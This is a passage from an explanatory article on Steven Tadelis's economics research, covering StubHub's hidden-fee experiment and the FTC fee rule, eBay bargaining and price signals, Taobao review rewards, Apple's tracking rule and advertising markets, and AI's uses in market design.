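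In an interview with Berkeley's business school, reported by Foy (2021) in *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees*, Tadelis said he couldn't think of "a good reason to allow this practice in any country" and called the harm to consumers clear. The experiment supports him less directly, because it measures spending rather than regret. Some buyers who paid more also sat closer to the stage, and according to the paper, sellers' reactions complicate any tally of gains and losses. The best evidence of harm is what people did at checkout. They had picked a ticket based on a false price, and when they saw the real one, they abandoned the ticket, started searching again or paid more than they had planned.

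The United States has since banned the practice for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), in force since 12 May 2025, requires any advertised price to include all mandatory fees, apart from government and shipping charges. Sellers may still set their own prices and itemise them. The commission argued that hidden fees spread because a business that shows its full price looks more expensive than one that doesn't. StubHub's history fits that argument well, since the company showed full prices for 20 months and then stopped. In slides titled *Price Transparency*, David Ovadia of the FTC lists the StubHub study among experiments on how buyers respond to visible prices.

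The FTC sent StubHub a warning letter about the rule in May 2025. It later alleged that the site had advertised tickets without their full price for the rule's first three days, 12 to 14 May. Demand was high then because the National Football League was about to announce its schedule. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson accused the company of choosing to "slow-walk compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *Stubhub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Ticket Prices Case* (2026). In April 2026 StubHub agreed to pay $10 million to people who bought tickets on those days. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026). The attorney general of Washington, D.C. had already sued StubHub in August 2024 over hidden fees and countdown timers, according to Deceptive Design, a website that collects examples of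 manipulative design.

### Car auctions and vaccine advertisements

Hiding a price raised StubHub's revenue, but Tadelis found that sellers at wholesale auctions, where dealers buy used cars, gained by revealing more. He and Florian Zettelmeyer ran an experiment there, published in 2015 as *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism*. Inspectors examined thousands of cars, and the auction house posted the reports for a random selection of them. Posting reports raised expected revenue even for cars in poor condition. Tadelis and Zettelmeyer's explanation is that several auctions run at once and a dealer can't watch them all. Some dealers want nearly new cars, and others want cheap ones for customers with little money. The reports helped dealers choose which auctions to attend, so each car drew more bidders who wanted that kind of car.

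In October 2021 Tadelis, Brad Larsen and four political scientists tested whether a YouTube ad could increase COVID-19 vaccinations. They made the ad from Fox News coverage of Donald Trump recommending the vaccine. They randomly chose 1,014 counties to receive it from about 2,000 with vaccination rates below 50% and fewer than a million residents. The ad reached over 6 million viewers in two and a half weeks and cost $96,409. Tadelis estimates that it led to 102.6 additional vaccinations per county, or about 104,000 in all, at 93 cents of advertising each. Other campaigns had paid between $24 and $82 per additional vaccination. The estimate is much less certain than the exact figures make it look. In a related analysis, a typical increase in the number of ads per resident led to 48 more vaccinations per county, with a standard error of 37, so the 95% range runs from about 24 fewer to 121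 more. The estimate of 102.6 comes from the same comparison of counties and is probably about as imprecise. But the ads cost so little that four additional vaccinations per county would have been enough to match the least expensive of the other campaigns.

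## Studies of platform records, and his account of AI in market design

Tadelis has also studied people's behavior outside experiments through company records, which are exact but easy to misread. In 2020 he and four co-authors published a study of federal employees whose paychecks fell by 40% during the US government shutdown of 2013. The government made up the difference within two weeks. Account records showed spending falling by 58 cents for every dollar of missing pay. According to the abstract on ExpertFile, that figure overstates how much families went without, because they also put off mortgage and credit card payments until the money arrived.

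The shutdown was a natural experiment because it changed when people got paid but not how much. Mitchell Hoffman and Tadelis had no such event to use when they studied managers at a large technology firm. They found that employees were less likely to leave if their manager scored well for people skills in staff surveys. Those managers might just have had contented teams to begin with, so the two economists also looked at employees who had recently joined the firm or changed managers. The results still suggested that good managers reduced departures, although they did not consistently improve most other outcomes.

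### Haggling on eBay

eBay's Best Offer feature lets a seller post a price and also invite lower offers. NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* sets out the rules. A buyer can pay the asking price or propose another one. The seller then has 48 hours to accept, refuse or make a counter-offer, after which the buyer has 48 hours to do the same, and so on for up to three rounds each. Game theorists had studied a very similar game for decades with few records of real people playing it. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, assembled over 88 million Best Offer listings, and in more than 25 million of them a buyer and a seller had bargained.

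In the simplest theory, each side knows what the item is worth to the other, so both can predict where the haggling would end and they agree at once. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. The rest took longer or ended without a deal, which theorists usually explain by private information. For example, a seller who turns down $150 may be showing that the item is worth more to her. People with more bargaining power or better alternatives also got better prices, as theory predicts.

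Other habits fitted none of the existing models. Buyers and sellers gave way gradually, and a concession from one side tended to bring one from the other. They also often split the difference. If a seller has asked $200 for a camera and a buyer has offered $140, an offer of $170 is unusually likely to come next and to succeed. In theory, the midpoint is not special, because a buyer who expects the seller to meet halfway should open at $100, which moves the midpoint to $150. The published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) attributes the habit to social norms that bargaining theory leaves out.

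In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) later found the habit of splitting the difference in seven settings, including injury claims, rickshaw fares and trade tariffs. They also showed that rational players with private information could end up doing this. Games of this kind usually have many possible equilibria, though, so theory allows for the habit but doesn't explain why people settle on this equilibrium.

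eBay's German site provided a natural experiment on why deals fail. On 23 May 2016 it began letting people on desktop computers attach a message to an offer, while people on mobile devices still could not. By comparing the two groups before and after, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, estimated that messages reduced failed negotiations by 14% among people who used them because of the change. People started writing messages immediately, but the benefit came later. The text of the messages suggests that frequent users had to learn how to use them.

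### Round prices and paid reviews

Sellers can also communicate through price. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12% lower but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. They interpret a round price as a signal that the seller is in a hurry and will take less. Economists call this cheap talk because any seller can list at $100 as easily as at $99. Buyers have reason to believe the signal only if patient sellers would lose by using it too.

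An invented example shows why they would. Suppose a precise asking price gives a 20% chance of selling for $80, and a round one gives a 24% chance of selling for $72. A seller with no use for the item can expect 0.20 × $80 = $16 from the precise price and 0.24 × $72 = $17.28 from the round one, so she should choose the round price. If keeping the item is worth $50 to her, her expected gain from selling is 0.20 × ($80 − $50) = $6 with the precise price and 0.24 × ($72 − $50) = $5.28 with the round one, so she should choose the precise price and wait.

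Worse goods could explain why sellers who choose round prices get low offers, but should not make a sale more likely. Backus and colleagues also found that these sellers were more likely to accept a similar offer, and that buyers were more likely to look at their listings. The size of the effect on sales is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015) put the increase in the chance of a sale at only 3 to 5%. They also reported that offers came 6 to 11 days sooner, and that house sales showed similar patterns.

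On Taobao, sellers could send a more expensive signal by paying buyers for feedback. If buyers get the money whatever they write, the offer can be a sign of quality rather than a bribe, even before anyone has written a review. Suppose two sellers list new lamps and each considers offering a dollar per review. The seller with good lamps would be paying for praise that brings in more customers, but the one with bad lamps would be paying people to warn others, so he would do better not to make the offer.

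Lingfang (Ivy) Li, Tadelis and Xiaolan Zhou (2020) found that sellers did behave this way, mostly offering rewards on high-quality products, especially ones with no established feedback. The rewards raised sales by 36%. In Tadelis's early theory, bad firms buy good names because clients never find out about the sale, whereas on Taobao the payment is public and buys an honest opinion, so good sellers have more to gain. Rewards also address eBay's problem of buyers who leave no feedback. But the argument fails if buyers feel obliged to give good reviews to sellers who pay them. The 36% increase also applies to products whose sellers chose to offer a reward. If every seller had to offer one, the offer would no longer distinguish good products from bad, and only the extra reviews would help.

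### Apple's privacy rule

Tadelis's work at eBay had shown that the company was wasting most of its search advertising. *Digital Advertising and Market Structure* (2024), which he wrote with Daniel Deisenroth, Utsav Manjeer, Zarak Sohail and Nils Wernerfelt, examines what happens to whole industries when advertising gets less effective. The study uses App Tracking Transparency, Apple's 2021 rule that apps must ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and sites.

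A shoe shop that advertises on Instagram can ask Meta, Instagram's owner, to find people likely to buy shoes. To do this, Meta needs to know which users bought shoes after seeing earlier ads. Most of those purchases happen on other companies' websites, where tracking code used to report them to Meta. From April 2021, iPhone users could easily refuse this tracking, and Meta lost much of the information. A year later, Tadelis told Barron's that the company had been "sitting on this treasure trove of people's preferences". An earlier experiment by Wernerfelt and others had shown that advertisers pay much more for each additional customer without such data.

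In theory, weaker ads can either lower or raise prices. If firms mostly use ads to take customers from each other, weaker ads save them all money. Profits rise, new firms enter and prices fall. If ads mostly bring in people who would not otherwise have bought, weaker ads shrink the market. Some firms close, and the remaining ones face less competition and charge more. The 2024 paper includes an equilibrium model of advertising and competition. According to Magnac (2025), in *Discussion of "Digital Advertising and Market Structure"*, the model predicts that under plausible conditions, weaker ads lead to less advertising, fewer firms and higher prices.

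A textbook model of competing shops, simpler than the one in the paper, shows how a smaller market can raise prices. Let M be the number of customers, N the number of shops, F the cost of keeping a shop open and t a measure of how much customers dislike a shop that doesn't quite suit them. Each shop adds a markup of t/N to its costs and serves M/N customers, so its profit is Mt/N² − F. New shops open until this profit reaches zero, which gives

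N = √(Mt/F).

If weaker ads reduce M by 2%, the number of shops falls by about 1% and the markup rises by about 1%.

To test which result occurs in practice, the economists compared the tenth of industries most exposed to Apple's rule with the least exposed tenth, before and after the rule. They used Meta's records to measure exposure as the share of each advertiser's earlier spending that had gone to people who later refused tracking. The share was 65% for clothing retailers and 31% for eSports. Part of the gap comes from Android users, whom Apple's rule does not cover. If prices rose by 12% in the most exposed industries and 9% in the least exposed, for example, the economists would attribute the extra 3 percentage points to the rule.

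The advertising figures cover 1.4 million US advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Prices and the number of business establishments come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's labour-statistics agency. In slides from May 2025, Deisenroth and colleagues reported these changes in the more exposed industries, relative to the less exposed ones:

| Outcome | Data | Change |
|---|---|---|
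| Campaigns aimed at immediate results such as sales | Meta | down 1.4 percentage points |
| Net exit from advertising on Meta | Meta | up about 50% |
| Advertising spending on Meta | Meta | down about 28% |
| Business establishments | Bureau of Labor Statistics | down 1% |
| Producer prices | Bureau of Labor Statistics | up 2.9% |

Advertisers who spent less than about $500,000 a year suffered more than larger advertisers. This fits the eBay research, in which ads worked best on people who did not yet know what a company sold.

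The advertising results are the most convincing, because Apple's rule affected Meta's ads directly. But the 28% drop covers only Meta, so it doesn't measure the change in total advertising. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, by Guy Aridor and colleagues, found that firms moved some of their spending to Google. Those that had depended most on Meta still lost substantial revenue compared with the others.

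The price increase is harder to explain. In the textbook model, having 1% fewer shops raises the markup by about 1%, and raises the price by less because the markup is only part of the price. An increase of 2.9% therefore needs a further cause. Firms may have passed on the higher cost of finding each customer, or prices in the exposed industries may have been rising faster for other reasons. Those industries include clothing, baby products and coffee shops, while the least exposed include telephone services and religious organisations. The pandemic and the inflation that followed could easily have affected the two groups differently.

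Magnac, an economist at Toulouse, raised this problem in January 2025. The method is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without Apple's rule. He also pointed out that the rule affected the comparison group, because around a third of its spending had gone to people who later refused tracking. The estimates therefore measure the effect of heavier exposure relative to lighter exposure, not the rule's full effect.

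In the paper's original abstract, Deisenroth and colleagues reported "increases in market concentration" and suggested that privacy regulation could harm firms and consumers. In the revised abstract, they report "fewer establishments" and warn of unintended consequences for competition. The new wording fits the evidence better, since a count of establishments doesn't show whether large firms have gained market share.

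Meta lost valuable data because of Apple's rule, so it had an interest in the findings. Outsiders cannot repeat the advertising analysis without Meta's records. Nils Wernerfelt was a director on Meta's economics and policy research team before he joined the Kellogg School of Management in 2023, according to the school's page on him. The study also puts no value on privacy and, according to its 2025 slides, cannot determine whether society is better or worse off.

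Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026), in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, argue the opposite. They cite evidence that fraud complaints fell after Apple's rule, and that the number of apps in its store dropped at first but then rose above its earlier level. In one experiment they describe, products from targeted ads tended to come from worse sellers and cost more than products people found by searching. If the shops that lost customers were selling poor goods at high prices, their losses may have helped buyers. Moradi and colleagues also note that the rule is one company's policy, although economists often use it to predict the effects of privacy laws. Tadelis and his co-authors have good evidence that weaker targeting hurts small advertisers, but much less evidence that privacy protection makes goods more expensive.

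### Artificial intelligence as a tool for market designers

Tadelis set out his views on AI most fully in a chapter with Paul Milgrom, who later shared a Nobel Prize for auction theory. In *How Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Can Impact Market Design*, Milgrom and Tadelis (2018) argued that better prediction helps the people who run markets anticipate supply and demand and spot transactions that are likely to go wrong.

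Their largest example is the auction in which the US government bought airwaves from television stations and sold them to mobile phone companies. Stations that stayed on the air had to share fewer channels without interfering with each other. The auction offered each station less and less money to give up its channel. Before each cut, software had to check that a channel would still be available for the station if it refused. This is like colouring a map with a limited number of colours so that no two neighbours match, but there were thousands of stations and the software had to repeat the check many times. The auction would have been impractical without quick answers, and machine learning helped the designers find the combination of programs that produced them fastest.

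Another example comes from eBay, where buyers can message a seller after paying. Tadelis, Dimitriy Masterov and Uwe Mayer searched these messages for words that suggest a bad experience. The larger the share of negative messages a seller received, the more likely its buyers were to stop shopping on eBay. Unlike effective percent positive, the messages can help a company identify unhappy buyers who left no feedback. A simple word search can confuse "it arrived broken" with "I was afraid it would arrive broken", but current language models can easily distinguish the two.

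In both examples, the market's operator uses the AI. Milgrom and Tadelis also considered other users. An outline of their talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* (2017), lists "shopbots" that compare prices, "pricebots" that charge customers different amounts, personalised search and automated bidding for ads. But shopbots of that time only found prices, and buyers had to do the rest themselves.

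AI agents can now take over much more of the purchase. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that search, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf. An agent can ask for dozens of quotes at once and keep trying long after a person would have given up. The hard part is knowing what the person wants. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else that is hard to put into words. An agent must also recognise when to stop and ask. Shahidi and colleagues expect lower costs for buyers, but they also expect agents to flood sellers with requests and sellers to make prices harder to compare.

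AI agents that shop for people could change several of the results Tadelis found at eBay and StubHub. An agent could go through the checkout on ten ticket sites and compare the full prices, which would make hidden fees less profitable. It could leave a rating after every purchase, since doing so takes almost no effort. It might also not favor round numbers or meeting halfway, unless it learned these habits from people. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a bargaining simulator for language models that uses eBay's Best Offer rules. Its evaluation draws on patterns from the 2020 study, such as the lower prices that patient buyers get.

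Tadelis has written little about this change. His later comments on AI, in the interview with Delphina, are about skilled workers and who gains from the new tools. RePEc's list of his work ends with the 2024 study of Apple's rule. Only the chapter with Milgrom has AI in its title, and no title on the list is about AI safety or governance.
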